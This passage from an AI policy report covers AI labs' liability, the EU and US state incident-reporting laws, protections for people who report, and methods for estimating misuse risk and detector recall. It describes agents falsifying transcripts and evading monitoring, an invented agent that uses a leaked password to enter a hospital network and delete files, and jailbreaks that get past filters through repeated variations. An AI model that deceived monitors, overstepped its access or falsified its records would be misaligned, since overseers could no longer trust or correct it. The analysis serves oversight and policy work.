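The fourth row shows why punitive damages could discourage monitoring even where constructive knowledge counts. These damages punish conscious disregard of a danger, so a lab that looks for problems and acts reasonably on what it finds should rarely owe them. The risk is greatest for a lab that detects far more than its staff can handle, because each unread or unanswered flag may later look like disregard.

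Courts also give companies some protection when they fix what they find. In federal court, a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. California's version of the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability, so the Raines may be able to use OpenAI's later changes to ChatGPT to support their strict liability claims. Even the federal rule usually protects only the repair, not the investigation that led to it.

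There is little public evidence that fear of liability has stopped an AI lab from doing a particular analysis. McGregor argues that companies avoid documenting harms because plaintiffs could obtain the records, and that many collect complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents. He gives no example of a lab cancelling a study for this reason. In the reported dispute at OpenAI, staff disagreed about whether to pass on what they had already found, and the lawyers cited privacy. The lack of examples is weak evidence that none exist, because a lab would probably discuss such a decision privately with its lawyers.

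The social media industry offers a closer but disputed parallel. Court filings made public in November 2025 allege that Meta ended a research project after finding that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious. Meta said it stopped because the study's method was flawed. Even if the allegation is true, it doesn't show whether Meta's managers feared lawsuits, bad publicity or a loss of users.

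## Reporting duties and legal protection for those who share

Fear of lawsuits gives labs a reason not to share their findings. The EU and three US states now require labs to report their most serious incidents to the authorities, but give them almost no legal protection for sharing what they learn.

### What the four laws require

The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 calculations. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary Code of Practice,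 published in July 2025, sets deadlines for these reports, and labs can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The American laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The earliest, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. The second is a catastrophic risk that comes true, which means a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The third is a lab losing control of a model that then kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit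 such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats these four almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in all three states. For New York's RAISE Act, the date and deadline in the table come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the recipient comes from the law firm Davis Polk. The event that triggers the deadline comes from Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which describes the version the governor signed in December 2025. The date for Illinois comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

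| Law | In effect | Recipient | Deadline | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
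| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Exempt from public-records requests |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | State records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief | Exempt from public-records requests |

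California and Illinois also require a lab to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The lab must tell whichever authority can deal with the danger, such as the police.

The exemptions in California and Illinois prevent journalists from getting a report from the state government, but an injured person's lawyers can still demand the lab's own copy in discovery. Both laws also leave existing legal remedies intact. State officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Each year from 2027, California will publish anonymised totals of the incidents labs report, and Illinois will do the same from 2029.

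California's SB 53 sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. The Illinois bill, in the version that passed the Senate, set the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The largest labs face a far more serious threat from the EU, which can fine a lab up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

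The Code is the only one of these texts that sets out monitoring after release in any detail. Signatories must gather information on whether a model's risks are still acceptable. The Code's examples include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, searches of public forums and code repositories, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. Because these are only examples, a lab could argue that it complies without analysing any conversations. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. It can be fined for not following its own document, so it would have to carry out a weekly search of its logs if it promised one, but it can also limit its obligations by promising little.

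A lab may eventually be able to follow one federal standard instead of several state ones. California may accept a federal rule with equivalent incident reporting, and Davis Polk describes a similar power in New York. Illinois also requires equivalent independent audits, so a federal rule without them could satisfy California but not Illinois.

### Protection for employees

California protects some people who share information. The protection covers staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. They can sue a lab that breaks this rule, whatever its revenue. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the lab must prove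 by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Engineers outside the safety teams have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and show its contents to officers and directors every quarter. This could matter in court because punitive damages in California depend on what a company's leaders took part in or approved, and a director who had received a warning this way would find it hard to claim that the board was never told.

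Illinois has similar protections, although the state Senate's version of its Act created no new right to sue. New York dropped its protections from the final law, along with a requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### One invented incident under four laws

Suppose that in early 2027 a customer asks an AI lab's agent to find cheaper delivery slots. The agent meets a login page, finds a leaked password online and uses it. The agent ends up in the network of a French hospital, where it deletes files that the surgeons' schedule depends on. The hospital cancels operations for two days and then restores the files. On Monday 1 March at nine in the morning, the lab receives an alert indicating that its agent was probably involved. On Thursday at nine, staff confirm it.

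| Law | If nobody is hurt | If a patient dies because of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably due by Saturday 6 March, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Same date, since the limit for breaches expires before the one for deaths |
| California | No report | Friday 19 March |
| New York | No report | Sunday 7 March |
| Illinois | No report | Thursday 4 March |

The Illinois deadline passes just as the staff become certain. California's deadline comes 15 days later, because "discovering" an incident most naturally means confirming it. A strict reader could instead count from Monday. The EU's two-day limit probably doesn't apply, since the hospital recovered and the disruption was not irreversible.

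The laws differ more on whether an incident must be reported than on when. If nobody is hurt, the three state laws would require a report only if the agent had also deceived the lab's monitors in a way that revealed a higher catastrophic risk. Even after a death, the lab's lawyers could argue that the lab never lost control of the agent, because the customer could have switched it off at any time. Neither California's law nor Illinois's defines "loss of control".

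SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Nobody is known to have been injured, so OpenAI's duty to report depended on the fourth kind of incident. The exception for tests may not have applied, because the agents had tried to falsify their transcripts during a test of hacking rather than deception. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first, even though it has the most to lose from a report, and outsiders may never learn that it made one.

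The state definitions also leave out most misuse by people. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people, far below the definition's threshold of 50, and nobody lost control of a model. The EU's definition could cover such a case if a court accepted that ChatGPT had indirectly led to the deaths. None of the four laws requires a lab to report near misses.

All four deadlines start from what the lab knows or believes, so a lab that never reads its logs may never have to report, unless its own published framework or the Code requires it to check them.

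### The precedent of child abuse material

American law on child sexual abuse material has for years combined a duty to report with legal protection for those who do. A provider that has actual knowledge of apparent abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000, or up to $1 million for a repeat offence. The statute expressly does not require providers to monitor their users or search for such material. It also protects them from most lawsuits over their reports, unless they acted with malice or recklessness.

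Congress had a constitutional reason to leave searching voluntary. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, and a company that searches on the government's orders may count as a government agent. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that the police needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched to known abuse material but that no Google employee had viewed. If Congress ordered AI labs to scan every conversation for weapons work, defendants would argue that each scan was a warrantless government search, and prosecutors might lose the evidence.

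The rule leads to very uneven searching. In 2023 Facebook made about 17.8 million reports to NCMEC, and Apple made 267. Apple's customers store and send enormous numbers of pictures, so the gap can't plausibly reflect how much abuse material each company carried. Facebook scanned heavily, while Apple had dropped a plan to scan photos being uploaded to its cloud storage and can't read end-to-end encrypted messages. A company can lawfully limit what it has to report by designing a product whose contents it can't see, and zero data retention gives an AI lab a similar option.

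Once a provider has found something, the incentive reverses. Failing to report it can be expensive, while reporting too much costs almost nothing, so providers send doubtful cases too. In 2024, Stanford researchers found that police were struggling to pick out urgent cases from a large volume of reports, many of which lacked basic information.

Many companies voluntarily search for abuse images, and hash matching makes this easy and accurate. Labs have no comparable method for finding weapons work or misbehaving agents, so they would probably search less than those companies do if the same rule governed AI incidents.

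### Three schemes that protect reporters

Other fields have tried to get more information by protecting those who provide it.

| Scheme | What it shields | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (1976) | The reporter's identity; also a pilot's licence and money, after an unintended violation reported within 10 days | Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations, and evidence the regulator finds elsewhere |
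| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act (2005) | Reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation, which most courts then can't demand | Medical records, other original records, and reports that state law requires |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | Companies that monitor their own networks or share signs of an attack in the way the Act prescribes | Liability for the break-in itself, and sharing that ignores the Act's privacy rules |

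The aviation scheme followed a crash that a warning might have prevented. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a reporting programme, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began receiving the reports and removing the names.

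Reports rose from around 400 a month in the early years to several thousand, partly because air traffic grew and forms moved online. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but nobody can say how much the reports contributed, because airlines also installed ground-proximity warnings and improved their training over the same period. NASA warns that voluntary reports cannot be used to measure how often a problem occurs. They are mostly useful as individual warnings, such as the one TWA never received.

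The evidence from hospitals is weaker. In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Nearly all of those considered it valuable, though hospitals are not neutral judges of a service they pay for. The inspector general's separate studies of Medicare patients found that 27% suffered some harm in hospital in October 2008, shortly before the scheme's rules took effect, and 25% in October 2018. The two studies are not perfectly comparable, and many other things changed in those ten years, but the results do rule out a dramatic improvement.

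Congress let the Act behind the cyber scheme lapse at the end of September 2025, revived it that November, and later extended it to 30 September 2026. Unless Congress has renewed it again, the Act no longer protects new sharing, although it still covers what companies shared while it was in force. Its record shows that legal protection alone doesn't keep companies sharing. The Act's protection didn't change between 2020 and 2022, but the homeland security department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of threat indicators in the government's automated exchange had fallen by 93% over that period, largely because one major contributor had stopped sharing.

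This Act deals only with threats to computer systems, so an AI lab could have used it to share the network addresses behind an espionage campaign, but not a conversation about a biological virus.

### What exists for AI

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement on sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities, announced in March 2025, is a contract. The members can therefore use it to promise one another secrecy, but not to block a victim's lawsuit or a court order to hand over documents. They also have no duty to tell the public what they exchange.

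Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor depend heavily on news reports. They can record a teenager's suicide when the parents sue, but not a best-of-N attack that a lab's classifier blocked. They also lack figures on total AI use, so their counts can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous or just getting more news coverage.

California came close to giving AI developers substantial legal protection. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an early draft of SB 813 contained a "certification shield" that would have given developers an affirmative defence if an approved private body had certified their model. Such a defence defeats certain claims even if the plaintiff proves the harm. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the plaintiff could try to rebut. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes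 both versions in its history of the bill.

Neither version survived in the law that California enacted on 9 September 2026. Under that law, the state designates expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed one of the standards identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This probably adds little, because juries in negligence cases can usually hear about compliance with industry standards anyway. Developers don't have to hire such an auditor, and failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make them liable.

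Its companion, AB 1405, may even increase a lab's legal exposure. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must describe each deficiency, suggest remedies where appropriate and state what it could not examine. It must keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years. The text does not make any of this material privileged, and an injured person's lawyers could ask for an auditor's account of a failure nearly a decade after the API logs behind it are gone.

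The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) went much further in the labs' favour. As introduced in February, the bill would have freed a developer from liability for critical harms it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A lab could have qualified without analysing any usage data. SB 315, which Illinois enacted in July, has no such protection.

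### What more protection would cost, and whom

The most ambitious proposal is a privilege for safety analysis, modelled on the one for hospitals. The hypothetical lab from the discussion of liability illustrates the stakes. Its monitoring prevents 30% of injuries but raises each remaining victim's chance of compensation from 10% to 20%. In this example, the lab's product would cause 1,000 injuries without monitoring, and a privilege would lower the chance of compensation with monitoring from 20% to 12%.

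| Policy | Injuries | Victims compensated | Victims not compensated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Monitoring, no privilege | 700 | 140 | 560 |
| Monitoring with privilege | 700 | 84 | 616 |

A lab that cares only about its legal costs will monitor with a privilege but not without one, so the privilege prevents 300 injuries. But if the lab would have monitored anyway, because it wants a better product or fears that a court will fault it for not looking, the privilege prevents no injuries and leaves 56 victims without compensation. A broad privilege would be risky because there is so little public evidence that fear of liability has stopped labs from doing particular analyses.

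The hospital scheme reduces that risk by leaving original records and legally required reports outside the privilege. An AI equivalent could protect a study of why a safeguard failed, but not the conversations, agents' logs or classifier scores that the lab stores in its ordinary work. Adam Raine's parents, for example, could still have demanded any scores that OpenAI recorded at the time. But if a lab deleted its logs after 30 days and the study stayed privileged, victims would have neither the evidence nor the analysis. A lab claiming the privilege should therefore have to preserve the records behind the study, which means keeping some users' conversations for longer.

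Legal protection for those who report can become immunity without accountability. The aviation scheme limits this risk by waiving penalties only for unintended violations that the pilot reports quickly, and it doesn't excuse accidents. A similar rule for labs could waive the state's fine for a late or mistaken safeguard while leaving injured people free to sue. The Illinois bill of February would instead have blocked victims' negligence claims in exchange for labs publishing documents.

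A regulator that depends on companies' cooperation can also become too lenient with them. In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It used a programme that spares airlines a penalty for problems they disclose and fix. An FAA supervisor let the aircraft keep flying before the inspections were done, and two FAA inspectors eventually took the matter to Congress. Southwest later agreed to pay $7.5 million. The new AI offices will have some of the same weaknesses. Much of what they receive will be confidential and written by the labs, and in New York and Illinois the large developers will pay for the oversight. Sending voluntary reports to a separate body, as pilots do with NASA, would help, although such a body couldn't order a lab to fix anything. From 2028, annual audits in Illinois will give officials at least one account of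 how a lab handles incidents besides the lab's own.

Protection can also encourage labs to watch their users too closely. In 2022 the New York Times described a father in San Francisco who photographed his small son's infected groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and Google reported him. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account. A law that punished labs for missing a dangerous user and protected them when they reported an innocent one would produce more such cases. Legislators could avoid much of this by protecting reports about how a model or safeguard behaved, with users' details removed, and leaving referrals of named people to the existing emergency exception.

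A research safe harbour is easier to defend because it doesn't deprive victims of evidence. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that labs promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. Signatories to the EU Code already make a similar promise to independent evaluators. The main danger is that attackers will pose as researchers. But this protection is for people who test a model from outside. Researchers who study a lab's usage data, as in Anthropic's pilot, need the lab's cooperation, and the lab still has to worry that a plaintiff will use what they find. Strauss and colleagues called for legal safe harbours to address this second problem.

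The case for protection looks strongest for near misses. If nobody was hurt, there is usually no victim whose lawsuit the protection could weaken. Another lab may also be about to make the same mistake. Anthropic's contractor chats without bioweapon filters, or a test environment that turns out to have internet access, are comparable to the near miss that United's pilots could have reported to TWA in 1974. A lab could describe the faulty setting to a neutral body without handing over any user's conversations.

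## Turning counts into risk estimates

Suppose a lab's reviewers confirm that three people tried to use its model for a serious attack last year. To estimate the harm it should expect, the lab still has to work out how many attempts it missed, how many attempts would succeed and how much damage each success would do.

### A threat model as a product

The simplest way to put numbers on a threat model is to multiply its steps:

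extra harm per year = N × s × (p₁ − p₀) × H

N is the number of attempts per year, and s is the chance that an attempt gets past the lab's safeguards. The attacker succeeds with probability p₁ with the model's help and p₀ without it, so the uplift is p₁ − p₀. H is the average harm per success. An invented example has 20 attempts a year, a 10% chance of passing the safeguards, success rates of 3% and 1%, and harm of $100 million per success. The extra harm is then 20 × 0.1 × 0.02 × $100 million, or $4 million a year.

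| Factor | Usage data | Experiments | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts (N) | Confirmed attempts, corrected for missed ones | Little help | Police records, victims' reports, other labs' cases |
| Passing the safeguards (s) | How often confirmed attackers got useful answers | Red-teaming and bug bounties | Jailbreaks in circulation |
| Uplift (p₁ − p₀) | What attackers ask for and how long they persist | Trials with and without the model | Success rates from before AI |
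| Harm (H) | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Damage from past attacks |

Usage data helps most with the first two factors, but the lab must define an attempt the same way for both. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and an attacker sends 50 variations of one request. If each variation's chance of getting through is independent of the others, at least one gets through 92% of the time. A lab that counts attackers for N should therefore use this 92% chance per attacker for s. If it used the 5% chance per request, its risk estimate would be about 18 times too low.

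Logs can't measure uplift, so the lab needs experiments. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, point out that the most informative experiments would need the cooperation of real attackers, and that it would be unethical to give a propaganda agency a new AI system to see how the agency uses it. They recommend asking whether a system can do a harmful task at all, how well it does the task, and whether people use it for that task in practice. Evidence of actual use can show that the threat model is wrong. In the 1980s, American analysts feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

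The formula also assumes that every attacker would have tried without the model. If someone attempts an attack only because of the model, their whole chance of success counts as added risk, since it would otherwise have been zero.

Multiplying averages can also mislead. Suppose half of the 20 attackers are experts, who get past the safeguards 20% of the time but gain nothing from the model. The other half are novices, who would gain four percentage points but never get past the safeguards. The averages are still 10% and two points, so the formula still gives $4 million, but the true extra harm is zero. A lab can avoid this error by calculating the risk separately for each type of attacker.

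### How published models get their numbers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the first detailed models of this kind. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, led the project. The model covers nine types of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each type, the researchers multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the economic damage per success. They calculated the chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each necessary step, such as entering a network, gaining control of more machines and copying out the data.

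They first estimated each factor assuming attackers get no real help from AI, and relied heavily on real incidents to do so. For example, their model of ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees started from an estimated 700 "affiliates", criminals who carry out attacks with a ransomware gang's software. They assumed that about 200 of these were skilled groups of about ten people and that 40% of the groups attacked firms of this size. Based on industry reports of past attacks, they estimated that 40% of those would both encrypt and steal data, and that 29% would break in through a software flaw. That left about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

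Attempts were harder to estimate because criminals rarely publicise their failures. One source reported 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would mean about 160,000 for each criminal. That figure probably included every phishing email or scan for weak systems. Murray and colleagues instead estimated each group's yearly attempts in three ways. They got 150 from the working time available, 350 from past successes, and 400 from how often a group needs a payout to stay motivated. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

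The figure of 350 attempts a year per group is weaker than it looks. Murray and colleagues got it by dividing about 35 successes a year by an assumed success rate of 10%, which is another of the model's estimates. The 35 is also doubtful, because it assumes three or four successes per person in a group of ten, but several of the underlying figures are per affiliate, and an affiliate can be a whole group. If those affiliates were groups, the estimate would fall to about 35 attempts a year, well below the bottom of the range.

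To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts considered AI systems able to solve hacking tasks of increasing difficulty, taken from two public benchmarks. For each factor and level of difficulty, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again. The ransomware model required 50 judgements from each expert in each round. For the other eight types of attack, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five invented experts, and one human expert checked the results.

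A computer then drew a value for each factor from one expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times for all the experts. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range of possible losses. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends the same combination of expert judgement and simulation where historical data are lacking.

Claude's estimates of probabilities for the ransomware model were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger rise in total risk than Claude's did, in places more than ten times as large. In the models, the AI of 2025 increased risk in seven of the nine types of attack. It appeared to reduce risk in the other two, partly because Claude gave narrower ranges than the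 original estimates, so the reduction may not be real. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

A lab could still use the structure. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and a lab's records can help estimate some of those quantities, especially the number of attempts. The lab would have to add the effect of its safeguards, since Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the AI. Their method can account for safeguards, but they left them out because jailbreaks still worked against the leading models.

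The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that records of AI incidents play little part in estimating uplift because they were still too scarce for robust quantitative analysis. It also describes a small test of whether expert review catches mistakes. The researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. One reviewer is a very small sample, but the test takes little effort, and a lab could use it on its own threat models.

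*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) studies a single threat, malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. It multiplies attackers' capability, their willingness and the likely damage, using past attacks and a survey of 17 to 21 experts and forecasters per round. If AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the most powerful kind of exploit within three months, the model implies roughly $1 billion to $10 billion more in expected damage a year from the first major worm attack. By default, this estimate assumes that anyone can download the AI without safeguards.

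A 2017 leak of exploits written by the US National Security Agency gave Halstead and Righetti unusually good evidence on capability. Attackers used the exploits within two months in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, which suggests that some attackers were already willing and had lacked only the exploits. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya, but estimate that the worst versions could have caused around $100 billion. WannaCry stopped after seven hours because it contained an accidental off switch, so an average of past damage reflects a good deal of luck.

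The survey also went out of date quickly. The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos proved much better at writing exploits than earlier models. For reasons like this, the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to update their threat models regularly.

### Updating an estimate with three cases

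A lab can combine expert estimates with its own counts using Bayes' rule, which shows how far new evidence should move an earlier estimate. Suppose experts expect 20 attempts a year at one kind of attack but are very unsure. The lab can represent this with a gamma distribution, a curve often used for uncertain rates, with a shape of 2 and a rate of 0.1. Its average is 2 ÷ 0.1, or 20, and under it there is a 90% chance that the true figure is between about 4 and 47.

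During the year, the lab confirms three attempts. It can analyse 60% of use (its coverage) and its recall there is 50%, so it detects 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, of all attempts. If attempts happen independently of one another, the updated average is

(2 + confirmed attempts) ÷ (0.1 + share detected)

which gives 5 ÷ 0.4, or 12.5 attempts a year. But if the lab really detects only 5% of attempts, the same count gives 5 ÷ 0.15, or about 33.

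| | Lab detects 30% | Lab detects 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Detections the experts' estimate implied | 6 | 1 |
| Detections confirmed | 3 | 3 |
| Updated estimate of attempts | 12.5 | 33 |
| 90% range | 5 to 23 | 13 to 61 |
| Extra harm with the earlier invented figures | $2.5 million | $6.7 million |

The estimates move in opposite directions because a lab with good detection should expect more than three detections, while a lab with poor detection should expect fewer. The estimate would stay at 20 if the lab detected 15% of cases. A lab that doesn't know whether its detection rate is above or below 15% can't tell whether the three cases should lower or raise its estimate.

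Averaging over the uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. If the lab initially considers detection rates of 30% and 5% equally likely, the three cases make 30% somewhat more likely, and the combined estimate comes to 20.5. After a year of looking for attempts, the lab's average estimate has hardly changed. The lab therefore has to measure its detection rate before it can learn from the cases it finds.

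### When a lab finds no cases

Suppose a lab screens 30 million account-months (an account-month is one account in use for one month) and confirms no grave misuse. If its recall is 50%, this is equivalent to a perfect search of 15 million account-months. If the true rate is q cases per account-month, the chance of finding none is

e^(−15,000,000 × q)

The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which the chance of finding no cases falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the limit is 3 ÷ 15,000,000, or 2 in 10 million. At any higher rate, the lab would have found at least one case more than 95% of the time.

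If the product had 50 million account-months of use in total, the limit still allows anywhere from zero to 10 cases. The calculation also assumes that the 20 million account-months the lab couldn't screen resemble the rest. If misuse is five times as common there, the limit allows up to 26 cases. If recall is really 5%, it allows up to 100, even if misuse is equally common in screened and unscreened use.

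A count of zero is more informative when combined with an earlier estimate. For the lab whose experts expected 20 attempts a year, a year with no confirmed attempts would lower the estimate to 5 if the lab detects 30% of attempts, but only to about 13 if it detects 5%.

### Four ways to measure recall

Recall is hard to measure because the lab doesn't know about the cases it missed. Each method compensates for this differently and has its own bias.

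The lab can estimate recall by planting artificial cases. If staff write 200 cases and the system catches 160, the measured recall is 80%. This does not reduce users' privacy. But the result is usually too high, because people who write test cases tend to think of the same warning signs as the people who built the classifier, while real attackers look for requests that it misses. Asking outside testers who have never seen the classifier to write the cases reduces this bias. The result can also be too low if a planted case lacks the months of account activity that would reveal a real attacker.

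Alternatively, people can read a random sample of conversations that the system didn't flag. This avoids relying on test writers' imagination, and it works well for common misuse. If 1% of those conversations are spam, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 100 cases. The method hardly works for rare misuse. If readers find nothing in 10,000 unflagged conversations, the 95% upper limit on the rate of missed misuse is 3 in 10,000, so a lab with 100 million conversations could still be missing 30,000 cases. Learning this would also intrude on the privacy of the people whose 10,000 conversations were read. Readers can also overlook misuse that only shows across several conversations, which makes recall look too high.

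The lab can find more missed cases with the same amount of reading by sampling conversations that scored just below the threshold for a flag. If there are 100,000 of these and readers find two real cases in a random 1,000, the lab has probably missed about 200 in that group. The lab still learns nothing about misuse that the classifier scored as harmless, which is the score a clever attacker would try to get.

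A lab can estimate the total number of cases, including those it missed, by comparing what two detectors find, such as a text classifier and a system that flags suspicious payment patterns. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some, release them and count how many marked fish turn up in a later catch. Suppose the classifier finds 40 real cases, the payment system finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The classifier found 20 of the payment system's 30 cases, so its recall is about 67%. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20, or 60 cases, of which the two detectors together found 50.

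This works only if the detectors make independent errors. Suppose there are 100 cases, and each detector catches 80% of the 50 obvious ones and 20% of the 50 well-hidden ones. Each detector then finds 50 cases, with 34 in common. The calculation gives a recall of 68% and a total of about 74 cases, although the true recall is 50%. The bias is worse if both detectors are language models with similar training. The loss of privacy is moderate, because reviewers have to confirm the flags from both detectors but needn't read unflagged conversations.

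Finally, the police, victims, journalists or other labs may tell the lab about misuse, and the lab can check whether it had already flagged the account. If it had flagged 5 of 12 such accounts, its recall is about 42%, though with so few cases the true figure could be from 15% to 72%. Outsiders mostly hear about attacks that succeeded. If the lab stops the attacks it detects, the successful ones are disproportionately those it missed, so this method tends to underestimate recall. It can overestimate recall for careless attackers, who are easier for both the lab and outsiders to catch. Staff need to open only the reported accounts, but the check is possible only if the lab hasn't already deleted the records.

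Using several methods with opposite biases can be enough to show whether an estimate should go up or down. Suppose the lab with three confirmed attempts and 60% coverage measures a recall of 80% with planted cases and 42% with outside cases. The updated estimates are about 9 and 14 attempts a year, both below the experts' estimate of 20. The result is still uncertain, because the range for the outside cases includes a recall as low as 15%, which would raise the estimate to 26. A few dozen more outside cases would help the lab more than several hundred more planted ones.

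Goldstein and Sastry noted in 2024 that nobody outside the AI companies had verified that the companies' monitoring would catch particular kinds of misuse. An outside evaluator could test this by planting cases of misuse without telling the monitoring team when, and then publishing the share the team caught.

### Common errors

A lab overestimates the number of attempts if it counts each flag as one. When misuse is rare, most flags are false alarms, and one attacker can set off hundreds of correct flags. If a classifier raises 600 flags, reviewers confirm 30, and those 30 come from three people, the lab should enter three in the formula. Published counts can be too low because they leave out undetected attackers. For example, Anthropic contributed results from its study of 832 banned accounts to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, but readers can't treat 832 as the total number of people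 who used Claude to attack others.

Changes in detection are easy to mistake for changes in behaviour. If a lab's recall rises from 40% to 80% and its confirmed cases rise from 40 to 72, actual misuse has fallen from 100 cases to 90. Changes in coverage can mislead in the same way. Anthropic, for example, may confirm more cases after its retention rule of June 2026 even if users behave as before. To separate changes in detection from changes in behaviour, a lab can run the old and new classifiers on the same traffic for a few weeks and compare what each finds. It should also publish the date of each major change along with its counts.

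A fall in attempts can have several causes too. Suppose attempts at one lab fall from ten to four after it strengthens its safeguards. If three of the six missing attackers gave up and three moved to another company's model, the lab's own risk has fallen by more than the public's. The lab would also be wrong to conclude from the low count that it no longer needs the safeguards. Attempts may be low because attackers expect to fail, so N could rise again if the lab made s larger. Estimating what would happen without safeguards requires evidence from a time or place without them, such as the use of openly downloadable models.

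The absence of a catastrophe so far does not prove that AI is safe. By late 2026, ChatGPT had been public for about four years. If AI had a 5% chance of contributing to a catastrophe each year, four years would still pass without one 81% of the time. With no events in four years, the 95% upper limit is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75 events a year, so the record rules out little except rates above one catastrophe every 16 months. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses the lack of recent biological attacks to set an upper limit on that risk. The limit is reasonable for the past, and a longer record tightens it. But it may not hold for the future, because most of the record comes from years when AI models were much less capable, and attackers who ignored earlier models may adopt later ones.

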